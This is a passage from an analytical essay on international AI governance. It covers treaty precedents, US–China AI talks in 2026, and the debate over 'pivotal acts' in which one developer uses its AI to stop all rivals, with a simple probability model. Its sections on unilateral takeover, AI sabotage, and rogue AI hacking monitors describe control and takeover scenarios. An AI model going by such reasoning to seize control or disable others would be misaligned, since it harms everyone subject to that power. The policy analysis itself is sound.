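In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI. They found that radical proposals for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be shallow and cynical. They also found that secrecy played an important and perhaps harmful part. So the MIRI draft is not necessarily too bold to be adopted, though many people assume it is. But the quarrel over who disarms first would probably return. Under the draft, the United States would keep using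 its better models while both countries stopped training new ones, which China might see as a way to hold it in second place. American officials could complain that they were giving up a lead, a drawback that Scher and colleagues concede.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded with a smaller aim. The five existing nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the other countries that joined agreed not to acquire any. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but only nine have it today. American promises to defend allies also helped limit the spread by giving countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons.

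A critic on LessWrong argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was useless because North Korea joined it and built a bomb anyway. A commenter replied that North Korea, though highly motivated, took 21 years from joining in 1985 to test its first bomb. The treaty doesn't explain all of that delay, since North Korea was also poor and had much to learn. But a similar result would not be enough for Scher and colleagues. They regard a single superintelligence built by anyone as comparable to a full nuclear war, so they would consider an AI treaty a failure if it held back nearly every country for decades but one superintelligence was eventually built.

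Inspectors also missed Iraq's work on a nuclear bomb in the 1980s, because it took place away from the declared nuclear sites they regularly visited. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed this, states agreed on stronger rules that let inspectors visit more places, but each country can choose whether to accept them. The MIRI draft addresses the same weakness by including searches for undeclared chips, since each side would assume that the other was hiding some.

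The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to check compliance, and the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme running for most of the period from the 1970s to the early 1990s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and for much of that time Western intelligence services did not realise how large it was. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could make the same argument about inspectors who ask to see their training code.

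A data center with enough chips to draw as much power as a town is at least as easy to find as a uranium plant. An algorithm is harder to find because, like a technique in biology, it can fit in a file or in someone's memory. An agreement that covers only chips might therefore work as the nuclear treaty did, for as long as dangerous AI requires many chips.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, is the clearest success. Every member of the UN has joined, and states have eliminated about 99 percent of the substances it controls. It succeeded partly because members restricted trade in these substances with countries outside, so a country that refused to join could lose its suppliers and its export markets. From 1990 rich members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The MIRI draft would similarly deny chips to countries that don't join. It offers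 less compensation to members, although Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding them with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. No payment would buy a substitute for superintelligence, but most countries have no prospect of building superintelligence themselves and might settle for cheap access to today's models.

These cases are famous, so they may mislead. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that states intended, but those on the environment, human rights, war, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make these other treaties work better.

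This supports the reply that a treaty is only as effective as its enforcement. It also counts against relying on the statements and non-binding pledges that make up most of what states have done about AI so far. But states choose which treaties to join, and they may accept enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply. In that case, adding penalties to an AI agreement would do less than the finding implies. The result for trade treaties is hopeful in one respect, because controls on chips are largely rules about who may sell what to whom. However, trade agreements work partly because both sides continually profit from them, while a member of the MIRI agreement would see no visible gain from preventing a disaster.

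### Agreements that do not need the UN

Most of the effective limits on nuclear weapons came from talks between the two countries that had the most of them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and inspectors from each side watched the other destroy them. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Hostile powers can therefore agree to let each other's inspectors in, but the arrangement may end when one of them loses confidence in it.

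A US–China agreement on AI would avoid the Russian, British and French vetoes in the Security Council and cover most of the world's leading developers from the start. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries could together bring in nearly everyone else through benefits and pressure. Including Taiwan would be awkward because it makes most AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice, where Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

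A coalition of willing states could start without China if it included the main suppliers for advanced chips. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control most of the equipment, manufacturing and memory that these chips require. They could set conditions on every sale, such as a promise to register large computing clusters. The coalition could therefore affect states that refused to join, unlike the countries that banned landmines without the great powers. But it would need the United States to take part, and China would have every reason to see it as an attempt to contain a rival rather than to reduce the danger from AI.

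States could also agree now on limits that begin later. In 2024 Otto Barten, who runs a Dutch non-profit called the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a conditional treaty. Its members would halt unsafe training if their AI safety institutes judged that loss of control was close. Governments that disagree about the danger could sign the same text, because one that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would expect the halt never to happen. The Montreal Protocol had a simpler condition. It took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no country had to accept limits alone.

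Nobody can reliably measure how close a model is to escaping control, whereas anyone can count ratifications. Scher and colleagues therefore reject waiting until a model seems close. They add that states have to stop before someone trains a dangerous system, since afterwards they would have to police everyone who runs a copy of it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Members would also be deciding whether the threshold had been reached when they had the most to lose by stopping. A conditional treaty might get around this with a measurable trigger, such as the size of a training run, but the trigger would have to change as algorithms improved.

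### The talks between the United States and China

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI risk through their trade negotiators. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first dialogue on AI held through the trade talks, but officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the September meeting, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported.

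A few days later in Washington, Trump and Xi endorsed the talks, which each side then described differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese state media did not use the term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Three days later, a Chinese spokesperson was still calling it an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

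The difference in wording could matter if the two sides ever negotiated a limit, because a ban on superintelligence would be hard to draft with a government that uses the word for products already on sale. The two accounts are close in substance. Both describe an exchange of views and a way to warn each other, and neither mentions a restriction.

Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One aim was to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. If the countries carried this out, they would have a shared procedure, which no UN process on AI has yet achieved.

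Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He first said the commitment covered "any military decisions", then said it covered only major operations, which would leave out an autonomous drone that picks its own target. Neither version appears in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. China's account of the meeting promised, in general terms, more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip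 row*).

The promised round of the dialogue was separate from the summit. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda and participant list. This shows that they had scheduled the round within the deadline, but not that it took place.

MIRI's proposed route to a treaty begins with steps of about this size. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure and would start tracking chips at home. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these two stages. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but neither government has announced the chip tracking or training-run notices that would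 make it possible to verify later limits.

Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead. Some commenters on LessWrong think that this is the main obstacle, and that the American government and its leading companies have decided to win the race whatever China offers. If they are right, Grace's suggestion that China propose a mutual slowdown would fail for now.

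The contest over chips may be making an agreement harder to verify. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The MIRI plan relies on inspectors having only a few companies to watch. If China makes its own advanced chips, they will have to follow a second supply chain, starting with equipment that foreign companies did not sell and may not be able to count.

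## What pessimism about institutions implies for strategy

Someone who expects governments to fail may conclude that one company or country should deal with the danger alone. Yudkowsky's writing is a good test of this inference because he has long doubted that governments would handle AI well, yet now wants a treaty.

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

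- A unanimous strategy requires everyone to cooperate, so a single defector can ruin it.
- A majoritarian strategy requires most members of a large group to cooperate, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the UN.
- A local strategy requires only one group with enough talent, money and determination for a specific task.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy could succeed if its supporters had decades, but he warned that history books mostly cover the movements that won, even though many more achieved nothing. Local strategies were usually the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is difficult but much easier than changing world politics.

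For AI, the choice of strategy depended on how much damage one bad system could do. If the damage was limited, it would be enough for most developers to be careful. But Yudkowsky expected AI to improve in a sharp jump, after which the first system to cross some threshold would decide everyone's future. He therefore favoured a local strategy, in which one group made sure that the first such system had goals that were good for people. He thought that slowing a dangerous technology was difficult and required most actors to cooperate, and that halting one usually required all of them to.

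### From pivotal acts to a treaty

In 2022 Yudkowsky still expected whoever had advanced AI first to take the decisive step, a "pivotal act". This is a single large action that ends the danger of unsafe AI, and people usually imagine one developer using its own AI to stop all others. His example was destroying the world's AI chips, and he argued that nothing much milder would be enough. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes his argument that stopping every other developer takes a lot of power, so an AI that can do it cannot be safe merely because it is weak.

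The following year he proposed an international ban in *TIME* magazine, and said states should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. By 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he was relying on states to stop the development of superintelligence. The essay helps explain the change. He thinks nobody currently knows how to build superintelligence safely, so a lone developer would have no trustworthy AI to act through. That alone makes a local strategy fail, however badly governments perform.

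Politicians had also surprised Yudkowsky. When the promoters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He thought his answer had plausibly had some effect, and wrote that politicians were sometimes "a lot more sensible" than he had been led to believe.

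The treaty he wants also differs from the unanimous halt he dismissed in 2008 because its members would use force against a state that defied it. One defector would therefore not ruin the plan if the strongest states stayed united. He is not optimistic about this. He told the *New York Times* that anything short of a global shutdown was "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. But someone can think a treaty is unlikely to work and still give it better odds than a lone developer.

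A unilateral strategy, which one company or state carries out without the agreement of the others it affects, also doesn't have to be coercive. A developer might force its rivals to stop. But a company or state might instead race for a lead, hoping to gain time for safety work or to set terms for everyone else, or it might hold back while others continue. These plans affect the chance of later cooperation very differently.

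### The quarrel over coercion

Critch wrote his 2022 essay after meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first developer of AGI should shut down its competitors by force. He argued that this intention does harm years before anyone could carry it out. Outsiders who sense a company's hostility will not want to work with it. Its employees, recruited for their willingness to defy the rest of the world, will begin to distrust one another as the company grows. If they do obtain a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, and may act rashly.

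Competitors will react too. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies will learn of the plan, fear for their own safety and race harder. Critch accepted that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies planning to do it themselves.

Wentworth replied that listing the drawbacks of unilateral acts is not enough without a comparison. In his view, a critic must show either that such an act is so bad that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would reduce that risk little more than aiming for joint action. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react, but he gave no figures. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without considering what would lead up to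 it, and that nobody could build an organisation capable of it without causing fear and panic along the way.

Another commenter asked what the developer would do the next day. Every government would then regard it as an enemy. Unless it could defend itself, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. To succeed, the developer would have to overpower or persuade every government, and might end up having to govern. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do this safely would be much easier to build than one that people could trust with anything.

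Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips once would not be enough, but thought there might be ways to prevent their replacement without military strength. The commenter was most impressed by the suggestion to copy trustworthy people into computers, where they could think for the equivalent of a thousand years and perhaps find a better plan. Even that seemed to need a very general AI. If the developer has to win over governments, pessimism about persuading them also counts against the unilateral plan.

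Some participants distinguished between planning to stop all unsafe AI and doing so if the opportunity arose. One thought it a bad idea to found a company with that intention, but said that a responsible team that found itself able to do it should probably go ahead, because by then regulation would evidently have failed and less careful developers would be close behind. In a later forum discussion, a critic objected that if every team reasons that it cannot leave the matter to others, they all race and the most reckless one wins. Someone replied that a world able to coordinate would never let a single team get into a position to act alone, so a team in that position would know that coordination had already failed.

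One compromise proposal was for the developer to approach governments first and keep unilateral action in reserve. A reader pointed out that unilateral action could easily become the real plan if the developer was not prepared to wait long. Rivals would also have no way to tell whether the developer was acting unilaterally as a last resort or had wanted to all along.

About a year after the original exchange, Wentworth wrote that his comment about governments should lose him some credit as a forecaster. The world had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more powerful AI, though he still did not expect a ban.

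### A process shared by many institutions

Critch still wanted humanity to change course drastically. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he proposed reaching the same outcome through many separate steps by many institutions. His example was a worldwide protective system that would secure the internet and physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one company imposed it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

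He thought a process would be safer because it would not have to change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be more practical because it would cause less alarm and would not require staff willing to attack other companies. He admitted that it would involve many coordination problems and did not predict that humanity would solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a blunt example of his own to be frank about how scary such plans are. Another reader asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in Russia or China. A third suspected that any computers capable of recognising a rogue AI would be complex enough for it to hack.

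The disagreement is partly about what "pivotal act" means. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* defines it as anything that takes humanity out of danger and leaves it able to flourish, so creating a global institution that regulated AI effectively would count, as would Yudkowsky's treaty. The essay argues that preventing unsafe AI everywhere requires a great deal of control over the world, and that people who prefer regulation are mistaken if they think it avoids this. A commenter objected that the term suggests one sudden action, when people and AI might reduce the risk gradually. The author replied that any series of steps can be given a single name.

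Yudkowsky was right that sharing the work does not remove the need for force, but it matters who uses that force. His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains why by contrasting violence from anywhere with force from known sources, under rules that people can learn and comply with to avoid it. A treaty can meet that standard, unlike a secret plan inside a company, and this brings him much closer to Critch than he was in 2022.

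A shared process could still concentrate power dangerously. One forum commenter argued that a regime able to prevent unauthorised AI for centuries would need so much surveillance that its rulers could suppress dissent and stay in power indefinitely. An advocate of regulation replied that many industries accept restrictions and that democracies would survive restrictions on AI. Neither could point to a close precedent. Dividing the powers of inspection and punishment among several states would give some protection against abuse, but would make the regime slower to act.

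### What an attempt would have to achieve

One participant in the 2022 dispute complained that nobody had done the "actual math" on how the arguments weigh against each other. A simple model with invented numbers partly addresses this complaint.

Let c be the chance that cooperation succeeds. If it fails, things still go well with probability b, perhaps because safe AI proves easier to build than expected. The chance of a good outcome is c + (1 − c)b.

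Now suppose a developer attempts a unilateral act that succeeds with probability u. If it fails, cooperation or luck may still lead to a good outcome, but the attempt has lowered their probabilities to c′ and b′. The chance of a good outcome is then u + (1 − u)(c′ + (1 − c′)b′). The table shows how large u must be before the attempt is the better choice.

| Assumptions | Good outcome without an attempt | Good outcome if an attempt fails | The attempt wins if u exceeds |
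|---|---|---|---|
| Fair hope of cooperation: c = 50%, c′ = 20%, b = 20%, b′ = 10% | 60% | 28% | 44% |
| Little hope of cooperation: c = 5%, c′ = 2%, b = 20%, b′ = 10% | 24% | 12% | 14% |
| No hope of cooperation: c = c′ = 0, b = 20%, b′ = 10% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Little hope of cooperation and none without it: c = 5%, c′ = 2%, b = b′ = 0 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| An attempt that costs nothing: c = c′ = 5%, b = b′ = 20% | 24% | 24% | 0% |

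Pessimism about institutions makes acting alone look better, because it lowers the chance of success needed to justify acting alone from 44 to 14 percent. But that threshold stays above zero as long as a failed attempt does any damage. Even someone who thinks cooperation is impossible should want at least an 11 percent chance of success before acting alone, because a failed attempt also spoils outcomes that would have been good without cooperation.

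This is why Wentworth's "orders of magnitude" don't settle the question. Suppose cooperation has one chance in a thousand of succeeding and a unilateral act is a hundred times likelier to succeed. The act then has a 10 percent chance of success, but it is still a slightly worse choice than cooperation if b is 20 percent and b′ is 10 percent. If b is zero, the act is much better. Wentworth's conclusion is therefore much stronger for someone who believes that nearly every future without a pivotal act ends in disaster.

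Another forum commenter gave a reason to think b might be fairly high. If developers learn to build AI that reliably does what people want, those systems could gather far more resources than any later, unsafe AI and defend against it. Stopping everyone else would then be necessary only if that technical work failed. A critic doubted that the public would tolerate the enormous expansion this defence might require.

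An estimate of u must also include the developer's chance of getting ahead of everyone else. If that chance is one in five, and the act would then work half the time, u is only 10 percent. Success must also mean a good outcome for people in general. A company able to stop all its rivals could probably rule them, so if half of the technically successful acts ended in tyranny, u would fall to 5 percent.

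Critch's argument depends on how much damage the intention does. One commenter thought it did little, because companies already have plenty of reason to race. If so, c′ might be 4 percent instead of 2, and b′ 19 percent instead of 10, which would lower the threshold from 14 percent to about 2. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company with such a plan would have strong reason to hide the plan.

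### Racing for a national lead

States rarely discuss pivotal acts, but some influential Americans have argued for getting far enough ahead in AI to decide what happens next. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner an overwhelming military advantage and thought it essential that the United States and its allies get it before China. He also thought a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time to make the technology safe.

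Aschenbrenner had little faith in an early treaty. Once the American and Chinese governments took superintelligence seriously, he argued, they would see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. An agreement would be unstable because either side could break out of it and win. On this view, persuading officials that AI is powerful makes agreement harder, and the United States should offer China a deal only after gaining a clear lead.

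Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to the hardware. It would use the resulting military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the bargain than to fight it. The plan requires the coalition's members to cooperate with each other, but they would act without the agreement of the states they meant to outpace.

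Both men thus hoped that racing would lead to cooperation later. In the model, this means that c′ could be higher than c. Suppose a lead doubles the chance of an eventual agreement from 5 to 10 percent, but haste cuts b from 20 to 10 percent. Racing would still need about a 6 percent chance of succeeding outright to beat the alternative, compared with 14 percent if it damaged cooperation. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether the rival responds to a lead by bargaining or by racing harder.

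The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a discouraging precedent, because even a monopoly on the bomb did not win Soviet agreement. The lead in AI is much smaller. If it is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a government can use that time for safety work only once. If the work takes longer, the government must choose between stopping anyway and continuing with a system it does not trust.

### Deterrence between rivals

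A state can also expect its rival to sabotage a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from three existing proposals: lift all restraints on AI, rely on a voluntary halt, or concentrate development in one government project that seeks a monopoly. Its own proposal is deterrence. The prospect of sabotage by rivals, from covert interference to open attack, should discourage a state from making an aggressive bid for superintelligence. The name for this arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, recalls the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

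Deterrence appeals to a pessimist because it relies on each state acting in its own interest, so it requires no treaty and very little trust. It is also an argument against Aschenbrenner's race, since China may attack the project meant to produce a lead if the prospect of that lead frightens it enough.

Deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing. A state that suffers a nuclear attack knows it, but a rival's training run may be hard to identify, and nobody can say which run will produce a system that its owners cannot control. Even if both states fear the same thing, they will sabotage ordinary commercial work if their threshold for acting is too low, and act too late if it is too high.

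Deterrence has the same weakness as the MIRI draft, because the United States and China could not openly attack each other's data centres without risking war. Covert sabotage lowers that risk, but the state that suffers it may miss the warning or blame an accident. To make their threats clear, rivals would have to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and to avoid mistakes they would need a way to check for those projects. An agreement would need the same two things first. Deterrence might therefore make cooperation easier, but it could equally give both governments a reason to hide their most advanced work.

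### When one company holds back

Yudkowsky thinks unilateral restraint is almost useless. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he imagines that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decides that the work must stop. Google would replace him. If Google itself stopped, its researchers would join other companies, and those companies would buy the chips. Closing down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay the same disaster, not save 5 percent of the people.

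This explains why he wants the law to treat all AI companies alike. According to The Decoder, he told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but "None of this makes a difference". When several companies are closely matched, he is probably right about the direct effect of one of them stopping. But his argument leaves out what other companies and governments may learn from seeing it stop.

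Anthropic's policy has moved towards his view of the incentives. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

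The reasoning is that if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world may be worse off. In the model, restraint might leave c unchanged and reduce b. But if every company adopts the same condition, nobody pauses in a close race, because nobody has a significant lead. This is true even if they all have inadequate safeguards and would all like to pause. A company with a large lead could pause, but it is also under the least pressure to hurry.

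A company would avoid this by promising to pause if its main competitors did so too and outsiders could confirm it. Such a promise offers the reassurance that players need in Grace's game with even odds of destruction, that they will not be holding back alone. A promise to pause only if the company has a lead gives a competitor no such reassurance, because the competitor can trigger it only by falling behind.

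The 2026 calls for a slower pace, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tried to overcome this problem. Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed on the need to slow down and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

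OpenAI's response is evidence that one company's restraint can influence its competitors. One company's promise drew a similar promise from another within days, without a treaty or a law. However, admitting evaluators is a much smaller commitment than pausing, and it slows development only if someone acts on what the evaluators find. Meta had delayed a model of its own, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Agreements between companies on how fast to develop their products may also conflict with competition law, so even the second of Amodei's steps probably needs help from governments.

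Amodei's 2024 and 2026 essays show how a person can combine strategies that seem opposed. In 2024 he argued for a lead over adversaries, and in 2026 for a pace that everyone could accept. A government could try to keep its lead while negotiating, but it can concede less the more that lead matters to it.

### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

Expecting cooperation to fail may help make it fail. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) names five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The first is confidence that others will cooperate. The others are a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate, a smaller gain from not cooperating when others do, and a worse result if nobody cooperates.

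In Grace's game, a player facing even odds of destruction should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other player will. Two governments that are each 85 percent sure will both hold back. If a few gloomy assessments lower their confidence to 75 percent, both will build, and each will see its suspicion confirmed. But if they were only 30 percent sure to begin with, a small change in either direction makes no difference. The American government's stated objections to global limits suggest that it is far below the threshold, so pessimistic essays on internet forums are unlikely to be what keeps it there.

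Confidence is also only one of the five factors. In the same game, a player that holds back while the other builds loses 10 units. If early detection let it resume work in time to cut that loss to 8, it would need to be only about 67 percent sure that the other side would hold back too. Pessimists about human nature can work on reducing that loss without asking anyone to become more trusting.

In the mathematical model of *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), cooperation can fail when people think the risk is much lower than it is. Failing to cooperate when it matters does more harm than cooperating unnecessarily, so exaggerating the consequences may be less harmful than understating them. However, the model does not include the harm from being caught exaggerating, which matters to campaigners whom officials already suspect of repeating company hype. The model also suggests that small groups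 and voluntary agreements can help cooperation spread.

Pessimism about the danger and pessimism about other people therefore have opposite effects. A government has more reason to hold back if it hears "this could kill everyone", and less if it hears "China will never stop". *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* raised a related worry that publicising the risk of an arms race could speed one up. Its author thought powerful governments were unlikely to leave advanced AI in private hands indefinitely, which made international hostility a serious concern, but feared that saying so too openly would encourage them to start.

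Keeping quiet about a rival's likely cheating is hardly possible now that presidents discuss the race in public. Nobody can design inspections to catch cheating they refuse to mention, either. Schubert distinguishes a warning from a prediction. Unlike the prediction "they will cheat", the warning "they will cheat unless we can check" gives negotiators something to do.

Pessimism can also affect where people put their effort, since someone who gives cooperation a 5 percent chance might think it pointless to try to persuade governments. In the model, however, raising c from 5 to 10 percent helps nearly as much as raising b from 20 to 25 percent, for example through research on making AI safe. The first change lifts the overall chance of a good outcome from 24 to 28 percent, and the second lifts it to just under 29 percent.

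If c is already 50 percent, a five-point improvement in c is still worth 4 points, while the same improvement in b is worth only 2.5. So a pessimist about institutions has more reason than an optimist to work on making AI safe without them, and almost as much reason to keep talking to governments. If Segerie is right that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, c may be the easier of the two to improve.
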